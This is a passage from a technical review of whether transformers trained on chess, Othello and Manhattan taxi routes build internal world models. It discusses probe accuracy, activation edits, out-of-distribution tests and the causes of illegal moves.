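In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on only the moves of 16 million human games from Lichess, one character at a time. In ordinary play, 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal, and a linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares from its activations. The larger network scored 69.6% against Stockfish at level 0, counting a draw as half a win.

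Karvonen then had the network play from positions reached by 20 randomly chosen legal moves. Its score fell to 16.7%, and the smaller network's score fell from 49.6% to 15.7%. Random openings can give either side an advantage, but that would pull the scores towards 50%, so it can't explain a fall this large.

Karvonen suggested that this may happen because the network learned to predict what people would play, rather than because it can't handle unfamiliar positions. People who open with 20 random-looking moves are probably bad at chess, so predicting weak moves would be correct. To test this explanation, he used a probe that classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 from the network's activations, with 90.5% accuracy on ordinary games. It put the player in the lower group in 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings.

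He also averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations during play. This raised the larger network's score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the same edit raised its score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so most of the gain came from removing a handicap specific to the random openings.

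The edit recovered about half of the lost performance. Karvonen writes in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same experiments, that it is hard to say whether the network struggles with unfamiliar games or a better edit would recover the rest. Playing strength is a poor measure of a world model in a network trained to imitate people. Legality is a better measure because players of every level make legal moves, but for games with random openings, Karvonen reports only the scores.

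### Legal moves after random play

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) measured legality in two existing networks, the version of Othello-GPT trained on about 132,000 human games and a chess network trained on about 2.9 million. They gave each network sequences of random legal moves, which human players would almost never produce, and checked whether its next move was legal. To confirm that these sequences differed from the training data, they counted how often the last two to six moves of a test sequence appeared in the training games, and found much lower counts than for human games.

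In Othello, the network's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, and 88% of the time after 15 moves. Accuracy was lowest between about 10 and 30 moves. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on memorised patterns at the beginning, and late in the game there are few empty squares to choose from. In chess, accuracy fell steadily as the sequences got longer.

Li and colleagues had found that the same kind of Othello network made illegal moves 5.17% of the time on ordinary human games. The average error on random games was about the same, so the shift seems to have raised the error very little overall. The 12% error after 15 moves could be due to the unfamiliar positions, or the middle of the game could be equally difficult in human games. A test on human games of the same length would settle this. The network was also already far from perfect, so a small effect of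 the shift would be hard to detect.

Rohekar and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside the networks. They used the last attention layer to infer which earlier moves had made later ones possible, and scored how clearly the layer revealed these relations. The networks were more likely to make legal moves when the score was high. Removing the attention heads with the lowest scores also did less damage than removing those with the highest. This suggests that the networks use some of these relations between moves, but it does not show that they represent the board correctly.

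### Searching for positions that cause failures

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested the legality of chess moves more aggressively. They trained 24 networks on human, computer-generated and random games, with only the moves as input. The best network made legal moves 99.98% of the time on new games from the same source. None of the 24 was sound, which they define as choosing a legal move after every valid sequence of moves.

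The strongest method plays against the network. At each turn, it tries every legal move and picks the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The network also played against an opponent that moved at random. The table shows how often one network, trained on 16 million human games, made at least one mistake in a game.

| Opening | Random opponent | Opponent that searches for errors |
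|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | Just under 40% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

These figures count games, while Mészáros and colleagues count moves. If a network has the same chance $p$ of an error at each of its $n$ moves, the chance of at least one error in a game is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Against a random opponent after an ordinary opening, the network made about 25 moves per game. Assuming the same number of moves throughout, failures in 10.7% of games correspond to an error rate of about 0.5% per move, and failures in 49.5% of games to about 2.7%, an increase of about sixfold. Even after 60 random moves, though, roughly 97% of the network's moves were probably acceptable, which is close to the legality rates for FEN strings with promoted pieces.

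Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the true rules of chess. The increase is good evidence that the network's accuracy depends on familiar positions, but it could have other causes. The random openings were longer than the ordinary ones, and tracking the position may get harder as a game goes on. Several of the other networks also broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. A fairer test would compare 60 random moves with 60 moves from a human game.

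They also count it as an error when a network predicts the end of a game that isn't over. This is questionable for networks trained on human games, because 70% of the games in this training set ended early, usually when a player resigned. A network that predicts a resignation may be correctly reproducing a pattern in its training data. After ordinary openings, most of this network's failures against the two opponents in the table were illegal moves, so counting early endings as errors does not account for the result.

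The type of illegal move can help show whether a network has the board position wrong or a rule wrong. If it moves a piece from an empty square or moves an opposing piece, it almost certainly has the position wrong. The most common errors, however, were attempts to move a piece that had no legal move and miscellaneous violations such as jumping over another piece. Either could come from a wrong position or a wrong rule.

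If an illegal move would be legal on the board that a probe reads from the network's activations, the network may have applied the right rule to the wrong position. Balogh and Jelasity checked this in games where the opponent chose moves to mislead the probe. For the network in the table, only 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board. In the other 81%, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the network played it anyway.

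They take this as a sign that the board the probe reads has little influence on the network's moves. But they probed only the last layer, where a network may already have turned the position into a choice of move. Karvonen's probe was most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and when he edited the board in the middle layers, the network's moves usually changed to fit the new position.

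## Reading and editing representations outside the training distribution

When a probe misreads the board after an unusual sequence of moves, the network may no longer encode the position correctly, or it may encode it in a form the probe wasn't trained to read. Three measurements help to distinguish these cases. Experimenters can train a probe on ordinary games and apply it unchanged to unusual ones. They can train a new probe on some of the unusual games and test it on others. They can also edit the activations during an unusual game and check whether the predicted moves change to match the edited board.

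| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Edit changes the moves correctly | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Yes | The network encodes the board as before and uses it |
| Accurate | Accurate | No | The board is still encoded, but the moves depend on something else |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Yes, along the new probe's directions | The code has moved, and the network uses the new one |
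| Inaccurate | Accurate | No | The activations contain enough information to work out the board, but perhaps only the probe does so |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Yes, along the old directions | The network could use a board but fails to compute it from these moves |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | No | There is no board, or its code is too complex for this kind of probe |

If the refitted probe does worse than the frozen one, it probably had too few training examples, since it could have learned the same weights. The fifth row roughly describes the maze network Stan. Adding an extra connection by editing Stan's internal representation sometimes worked, even though the network failed when the input text contained an extra connection. A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal output.

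*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a case where a frozen probe fails but a refitted one succeeds. Its probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The activations for correct and incorrect answers are partly separate on familiar data, but this separation largely disappears along the directions that a probe learned from a different task. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data still work well, so the activations still contain the information but encode it differently.

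Frozen probes sometimes still work outside the training distribution. *Legible Failures* (2026) used one to detect when a language model had linked the wrong items in its input. In all six models tested, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the experimenters changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interfering material. When they made two of these changes at once, the probe was still better in five of the six. Experimenters therefore have to check a frozen probe separately for each kind of shift.

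### Baselines for probe accuracy

A probe's score can fall for reasons unrelated to the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from some simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The useful figure is how much of the gap the probe covers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

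Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, the network has to infer how much their true effects differ. When a shift made the individual studies noisier relative to those differences, the $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the network still extracted about the same share of the available information, so the lower $R^2$ is not evidence of a damaged representation.

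In Othello, the ceiling is always 100%, because the moves determine the board exactly. The floor is also high, since Garg found that a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores every flip gets 80% of squares right. The original linear probe for black, white and empty squares was about 74% accurate, which is below this floor. The linear probe for the mover's and the opponent's discs reaches 99% against a floor of 81%, so it covers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

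The floor is the accuracy a probe can reach while ignoring flips, so it depends on how many flips the games contain. If an unusual set of games had fewer flips, the floor might rise from 80% to 88%. A probe with 90% accuracy would then cover only 17% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, compared with 50% on ordinary games. Experimenters therefore need to recompute the floor on the shifted data.

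A network with random weights is another necessary control, especially for refitted probes, which receive correct labels for the new data. If a probe refitted on the random network does equally well, its accuracy is not evidence of anything learned in training. This control can itself go wrong, and if its accuracy is too low, the trained network looks better than it should. Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% accuracy from linear probes on a random network, while Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37%. A linear probe can easily learn to always answer "empty", which would score about 53%, so the lower figures probably reflect a difference in fitting or scoring.

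The probe also needs a proper test set of its own. Li and colleagues randomly split individual pairs of activations and square contents, so positions from the same game could end up in both training and test data. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games, as did *From States to Dynamics*, which reports 99.4% accuracy in a middle layer. Testing on separate games is better, but because the split is still random, it can't show whether a probe has found a general code or has learned a correction for each familiar kind of position.

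### Withholding regions from the probe

In the best-known attempt to solve this problem, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes that predicted a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the place's name. They used Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes were accurate enough to draw a recognisable world map.

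Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the map might belong to the probe. Suppose the model only represents which country each place is in, with a feature $f_c$ that is 1 for places in country $c$ and 0 otherwise. A probe could then learn

$$\text{latitude}=\sum_c \text{lat}_c\, f_c,$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the average latitude of the country. It would put every place near the middle of the right country, although the model itself had no idea where the countries were.

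To test this, they withheld one country at a time from the probe's training data, and did the same with American states, New York boroughs and periods of time. They measured proximity error, the share of other places that the probe puts closer to a place's true location than it puts the place itself. Random predictions score 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Data | Withheld block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block withheld |
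|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The errors rose a lot for places but stayed well below chance, except in New York. The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of membership features could also explain the result. A probe could use a feature for Europe, for example, to put France roughly in the right place without being trained on any French towns. The small increases for dates are less impressive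 than they look, because most withheld periods lie between two periods in the probe's training data.

Garg later compared these probes with a baseline that used only the spelling of place names. Counts of short letter sequences gave an $R^2$ of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for American ones. The published probes closed 63% to 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the claim about the world map largely holds. For New York, spelling alone gave 0.33, compared with 0.22 for probes on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest, so the claim about New York does not hold. These baselines use the original random split. The test on withheld countries needs a separate baseline, because spelling alone might place a withheld Peru near its Spanish-speaking neighbours.

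Gurnee and Tegmark separately tested whether the model uses these features. In all three cases they show, fixing the activation of a single neuron that tracks release dates changed the model's prediction of when a song, film or book appeared. The experiment used ordinary prompts, so it does not show whether the model would use its map for a withheld country.

The same method must be adapted for Othello, because the probe has separate weights for each square. Withholding every label for A4 would leave no data to train the A4 probe. Experimenters could instead withhold one kind of position, such as every board where the disc on A4 has flipped more than twice. They could also try to predict the weights for A4 from those of the surrounding squares. Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights and found that neighbouring squares form something like a grid. Probes on a random network gave a jumbled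 version of the same grid, so this test would also need a random-network control.

### Edits to impossible boards

The most extreme shift in the Othello work was an intervention, which Li and colleagues tested on two sets of 1,000 cases, changing a single square in each case. One set contained edited boards that could occur in a legal game, and the other contained impossible ones. For example, the first move always leaves four black discs and one white disc, so turning a black disc white gives an impossible board.

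With the edit, the network's predictions for unreachable boards had an average of 0.06 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.59 without it. For reachable boards, the averages were 0.12 with the edit and 2.68 without it. The difference between 0.06 and 0.12 doesn't mean that the network handles unreachable boards better, because the two sets contain different positions and both averages are close to zero.

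Nanda and colleagues in effect ran a second test of this kind when they erased discs. Every move adds one disc, so the board always has $n+4$ discs after $n$ moves, and a board with one disc erased can't occur at that point in any game. The network averaged 0.02 errors after these edits, compared with 2.73 without them.

These results are impressive, but they test only half of the computation $L(\sigma(s))$, where $\sigma$ gives the board after the moves $s$ and $L$ gives the legal moves on that board. The experiment replaces the network's representation of $\sigma(s)$ with a new board $B'$ and compares the output with $L(B')$. The transcript is still an ordinary legal game, so the part of the network that computes the board receives nothing unusual. The experiment therefore tests only $L$ outside the training distribution.

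Impossible boards cannot test $\sigma$, because no legal transcript leads to them. Testing $\sigma$ requires legal but unusual transcripts, and both frozen and refitted probes. Rohekar and colleagues gave random games to a network trained on human games, and their experiment would be a good place to add these probes. The probes would show whether the network made illegal moves because it represented the board incorrectly or because it used a correct representation incorrectly.

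The two parts seem hard to separate completely. In one example from Li and colleagues' paper, they changed the model's representation of the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The edit lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. Those layers apparently continue to compute the board state from the moves, and the intervention succeeds by repeatedly overwriting the result.

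Nanda and colleagues came closer to testing $\sigma$. They found a direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move, and subtracted it for one of those discs. The predicted moves then tended to match a board where that disc had not flipped. They averaged 0.486 errors against that board, compared with 1.686 without the edit. This method is less reliable than editing the board directly, and the experiment used ordinary games.

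The edits also don't show that the network has a general rule for legal moves. A single line of discs is enough to make a move legal, and an impossible board can consist entirely of familiar lines. If one disc changes colour, the lines through it usually still look like lines from ordinary games. A network with a separate rule for each of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal would therefore also pass the editing test.

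### The case for local heuristics

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT contains many rules of this kind. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work, a neuron near the start of the network. If the latest move was at A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who just moved. The rule applies only to this row, and it is often right because such a move often captures along the row. But it ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it is wrong if, say, the move captured only along a diagonal.

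Singh and colleagues then searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They limited each tree to a depth of four questions. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

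The trees also passed two causal tests. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees' output, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

For the second test, Singh and colleagues switched off only the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, such as a diagonal capture that makes a move at H3 legal. On the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is specific but incomplete, since the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the targeted positions. They conclude that the network has other mechanisms that their trees miss. They also mention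 circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow rules of this type.

Some people take these findings as evidence against a world model, but a set of heuristics can still compute a board. Suppose 15 partial rules vote on the colour of a disc, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{i=8}^{15}\binom{15}{i}p^i(1-p)^{15-i}.$$

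For $p=0.8$, this is 99.6%. A network that used the resulting board to choose its moves would still have a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which sets no condition on how the network computes the board. Many of the neurons that Singh and colleagues found take the board as input, which is evidence that the network uses it.

The architecture also makes separate rules for each square likely. A conventional program would update the board after every move and loop over the squares. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this, since it would need about 60 layers to update the board once per move. It has to work on many squares in parallel, with separate neurons for each. Even if all these neurons followed the same rule, they would look like a large collection of local checks when examined one by one. So finding neurons for particular squares is weak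 evidence about whether the network's rules have a common form.

The two views do make different predictions about unusual games. In the voting example, if a shift lowers the accuracy of each rule from 80% to 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time. A modest loss for each heuristic becomes a large loss for the board. A general procedure for flipping discs would not depend on how often the heuristics happen to be right. (Real heuristics are unlikely to make independent errors, so the exact numbers are only illustrative.)

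Experimenters could test this on the existing Othello-GPT by searching for legal games in which as many of the known partial rules as possible give the wrong answer. These games would still be in the support of the training distribution, and the ordinary rules of Othello would apply, so the test would be fair. The comparison games should have the same length and a similar number of flips. If the network relies on the partial rules, a frozen probe should misread the squares where they fail, and its errors should match the wrong answers those rules give. If the network has a general procedure, errors should be no more common than in the comparison games.

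If the rule for B4 is wrong in nearly all of the selected games, a probe refitted on those games could learn to reverse the network's answer for B4 and appear to recover the board. The experimenters should therefore refit the probe on games that break some of the rules and test it on games that break others. A pass would still be less informative than a failure, because the network might have other heuristics that nobody has found. The experiment with withheld diagonal captures avoids that problem, but it requires training a new network.

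### Probes that work across rule variants

Chawla and colleagues kept the board the same and varied the rules. In one variant, a capture flips only the two discs at the ends of the outflanked run. In another, called DelFlank, the starting position is different, a move is legal if it touches one of the mover's own discs, and captured discs disappear. A third variant keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the tokens for the squares. Each mixed network trained on two games, with 20 million transcripts from each, and all but one of the pairs included ordinary Othello.

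A board probe was fitted for each game, and the probes' directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. For ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips, the similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For DelFlank it was about 0.67, and it rose above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation that aligned the two sets of directions as closely as possible. With scrambled tokens, it was 0.03 before the rotation and 0.98 after it. The similarities after rotation should be compared with a baseline of 0.68, which is what the best rotation gives for random probes.

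Chawla and colleagues used the probe for ordinary Othello to edit the model's representation of the board during games of DelFlank and of the variant with fewer flips. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as edits made with each variant's own probe. A probe fitted on one distribution can therefore remain valid on another, even when the rules differ.

However, the network was trained on both games, so neither was a distribution shift for it, and using one representation of the board may just be the most efficient way to predict both. The results also come from a single architecture, with equal amounts of data from the two games and one random seed for each network.

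One experiment goes outside the training distribution, or very nearly. It uses move sequences that are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, which quickly become rare in DelFlank as games get longer. Among 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to be legal in both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. On these shared sequences, a probe for the DelFlank board, fitted on ordinary DelFlank games, was only about 67% accurate, while the probe for the ordinary Othello board was about 99% accurate.

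They then added to an early layer's activations a vector that represents the difference between the two games, and the accuracy of the frozen DelFlank probe rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. The network could therefore still produce the old code, and at least part of the fall happened because it had stopped computing the DelFlank board. Without a refitted probe, it is unclear whether the rest of the board was missing or encoded differently. The 67.1% may also overstate how much of the DelFlank board remained, because the two games' boards agree on some squares. A long sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, so the DelFlank board is useless for predicting the next move and losing it was not a mistake.

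A stricter test would withhold one combination of starting position and flipping rule from training. Experimenters could define four games by pairing two starting positions with two flipping rules, and begin each transcript with one token for the position and another for the rule. They would train a network on three of the games and test it on the fourth, whose tokens would both have appeared in training. A network that had learned the three games separately would probably use the wrong starting position or flipping rule, and a frozen probe could show which one.

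## The Manhattan taxi model: illegal routes and an accurate internal map

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded from the models' behaviour that they were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined the activations of one of these networks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a preprint from September 2026, they reported that it contains an accurate map and makes illegal moves because it loses track of its position.

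The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. A training route begins with tokens for its origin and destination, continues with moves such as N, NE and E, and ends with a token for arrival. Each move is one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. As in Othello, the transcript omits the position after each move, so the network has to infer it.

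Vafa and colleagues built three training sets from these streets. The *shortest paths* set has 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride. For the *noisy shortest paths* set, they added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and recomputed the routes under 50 different sets of delays, which gave 31 million routes. The *random walks* set has 91 million routes that start anywhere, take a random street at each intersection and stop after a random number of moves, up to 100. The network trained on shortest paths has 89 million parameters, and the networks trained on the other two sets have 1.5 billion each.

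All three networks did well on the usual measures. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all of the next moves they ranked highest were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

### Two routes to the same corner

A network can make legal moves without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A column is legal until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time. Two positions in this game may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test of the next move can't show whether a network distinguishes them.

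Their two metrics therefore compare longer continuations. Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One drives east and then north, the other drives north and then east, and both reach the same intersection. Every continuation that is legal for one taxi is then legal for the other. The compression metric samples 30 complete continuations from the network after the first route, then checks that the network gives every move in them a probability of at least 1% after the second route. The pair fails if any move falls below that threshold, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

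The distinction metric uses routes to different corners. If one taxi is a block further north than the other, "north, north, north" might be legal for the southern taxi but run out of road for the northern one. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after route $s_1$ but not after route $s_2$, and let $L_m(s)$ be the continuations that the network accepts after $s$. Distinction recall is

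$$\frac{|B\cap (L_m(s_1)\setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|},$$

the share of real differences that the network reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the network's own differences that are real. Vafa and colleagues applied both metrics to the taxi networks and to the two versions of Othello-GPT.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
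| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks trained on shortest paths have low recall partly because of how recall is defined. A perfect predictor of shortest routes gives almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it rejects many continuations that the metric counts as valid. The same applies to the championship network, because strong players avoid many legal moves. The Manhattan test routes also came from random walks, which are very different from the shortest routes used in training.

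Neither objection applies to the random-walk network, because its training routes include every kind of legal turn. However, its compression score of 0.50 depends heavily on the threshold. In a smaller sample, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79, with distinction precision at 1.00 and recall at 0.97. At an even lower threshold, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. The test is also very strict. If a continuation lasts 60 moves, a pair passes only when all 1,800 predictions clear the threshold.

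### The reconstructed map and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues visualised the errors by drawing the map implied by 6,400 of each network's routes between randomly chosen intersections. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever it can. At an illegal move, it adds a false street in the direction of the move, choosing the endpoint that lets the route continue as long as possible. The map for the random-walk network contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and flyovers that cross other streets.

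To test whether a network with the right map could produce this picture through occasional slips, they took valid routes and changed one random move in 20% of them, matching the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. This rules out slips that are independent of the rest of the route, but not errors in which the network loses track of its position. After a random slip, the rest of the route still fits the true position, so one short false street can account for it. If the network instead continues as if it were at another intersection, the algorithm may need a false street to that intersection, which could easily look like a flyover.

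They also tested the networks with detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with either a random legal move or the legal move the network ranked lowest. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes, with results for random detours before the slash and for lowest-ranked detours after it.

| Training set | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
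|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 / 99 | 69 / 66 | 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 / 96 | 52 / 64 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random walks | 99 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 74 / 51 |

An average route in the shortest-paths set has about 38 moves. At a detour rate of 1%, the chance of completing such a route without a detour is $0.99^{38}$, or 68%, almost exactly the network's success rate. For the noisy set, with about 52 moves per route, the chance is 59%. These two networks therefore seem to fail nearly every time they are forced to detour, though the comparison is rough because a forced move sometimes matches the network's own choice. The random-walk network performs well until half of its moves are forced.

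In Othello, the network trained on synthetic games completed 96% to 99% of its games legally at every detour rate from 1% to 50%. The network trained on championship games completed 100% of its games legally without detours, but only 66% to 70% at a 1% detour rate and at most 5% at 10%. At the 1% rate, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour, so this network made an illegal move in roughly 70% of the games that had at least one detour.

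### Intersections and streets in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network, the best of the three taxi networks and the source of the map with flyovers. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average. This section calls the resulting direction the intersection's code. To read the taxi's position on a new route, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

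They then edited the position encoded in the network's activations. Each test used two intersections that were one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's code from the activations and added the other's. In 200 such cases, the network chose the move correct from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the codes of random intersections. Across all the cases they tested, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

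To have a map, the network must represent how intersections connect as well as the intersections themselves. Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe for each of the eight moves to predict the code of the intersection that the move leads to. They left a quarter of the starting intersections out of the probes' training, as Gurnee and Tegmark had done with countries. On those intersections, the probes picked the correct next intersection out of 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% with shuffled labels.

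The network chooses among legal moves using a separate signal in its activations that encodes the direction of the destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this signal a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

### How an accurate map leads to an illegal move

Even a long random walk usually ends fairly close to where it started, so the origin and destination of a ride in the training distribution are typically 9 moves apart. The routes used to reconstruct the map are much harder, with a median distance of 32 moves. On these routes, the network reached 81% of destinations and made an illegal move in 8.5% of rides.

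Beckmann and colleagues found that 57.4% of the illegal moves happened when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This was true of 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides and 5.4% of positions in the test. An illegal move was therefore about 24 times as likely in these positions as elsewhere in the test.

The network stores each intersection as a code in an activation vector of 1,600 numbers. There are 4,516 codes, and most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions, so the codes have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48°. When the network represents one intersection strongly, the codes that overlap with that intersection's code also become partly active.

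This does no harm as long as the true intersection's signal is strong. Let $w$ be the strength of that signal, $\theta$ the angle between the true code and a wrong one, and $e$ the additional activity that noise causes along the wrong code. The wrong intersection becomes the most active one when

$$w\cos\theta+e>w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad e>w(1-\cos\theta).$$

At a signal strength of 360, noise must reach at least 126 for a wrong code with a cosine of 0.65 to take over, and at least 331 for a nearly unrelated code with a cosine of 0.08. If the signal falls to 171, noise of 157 is enough for the unrelated code. Beckmann and colleagues report these signal strengths and cosines as medians for mild and severe failures.

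The position signal weakens as the destination gets further away and when the route so far is unlikely. It is unclear why the signal should depend on the destination, but replacing only the destination token with one for a more distant place weakened it in 87% of cases. Noise increases with the number of moves. Late in a long ride to a distant place, the signal becomes much weaker than usual while the noise is also high.

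The network can mistake one intersection for another and still make a legal move. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, so the most likely confusions are often harmless. The network also estimates its position partly from its earlier estimates, which can correct a brief confusion. An illegal move usually requires the signal for the true intersection to be weak enough that one with different exits replaces it or at least influences the choice of move.

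To test this account, Beckmann and colleagues took positions where the network was working normally and added the code of a wrong intersection. In up to 48% of cases, the network's top move became illegal at the true position, and every such move was legal at the added intersection. The network was applying the right rule to the wrong position, an error that Balogh and Jelasity had looked for in chess but seldom found.

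A single forced detour disturbs the position signal no more than a move the network chose itself. But forcing the lowest-ranked legal move usually sends the taxi away from its destination, and after many such moves the taxi is far off on a long, improbable route.

The same explanation accounts for many failures on the compression test. The network identifies the intersection where both routes end but loses track of its position later, during the continuation. In a sample of 146 pairs of routes, 94 failed the test, yet the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection in every pair. In another experiment, Beckmann and colleagues kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away.

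### Reinforcing the correct position

If the map is sound and the position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should prevent errors. Beckmann and colleagues added the code of the true intersection after every move and repeated the three tests. (Without the edit, their detour test, which forces the lowest-ranked legal move 75% of the time, gave a higher success rate than the 51% in the original study.)

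| Test | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides in the first test but only about a quarter of the failures with detours. In some of the detour failures, the taxi made no illegal move but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. Still, more than a quarter of the detour rides failed even with constant help, so a weak position signal may not fully explain those failures.

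The edit also relies on information that the network doesn't have. The experimenters followed each ride on the real map and supplied the correct position. The improvement therefore shows that the network can use an accurate position when given one, but not that it could produce that position by itself.

### What narrow routes leave unlearned

The networks trained on shortest paths appear to have much less accurate internal maps. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three original networks and on a small one from a later study, also trained on random walks.

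| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks | Random walks, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Intersections where position edits usually work | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Intersections with all legal moves read correctly | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
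| Error in steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° |

The first row exaggerates the difference because its results depend on how position is read from the activations. In the shortest-paths network, a linear probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. The activations therefore contain much more information about position than one would infer from the 12.7% figure. But edits along the probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits using the averages, so the network does not seem to use most of the information the probe can read.

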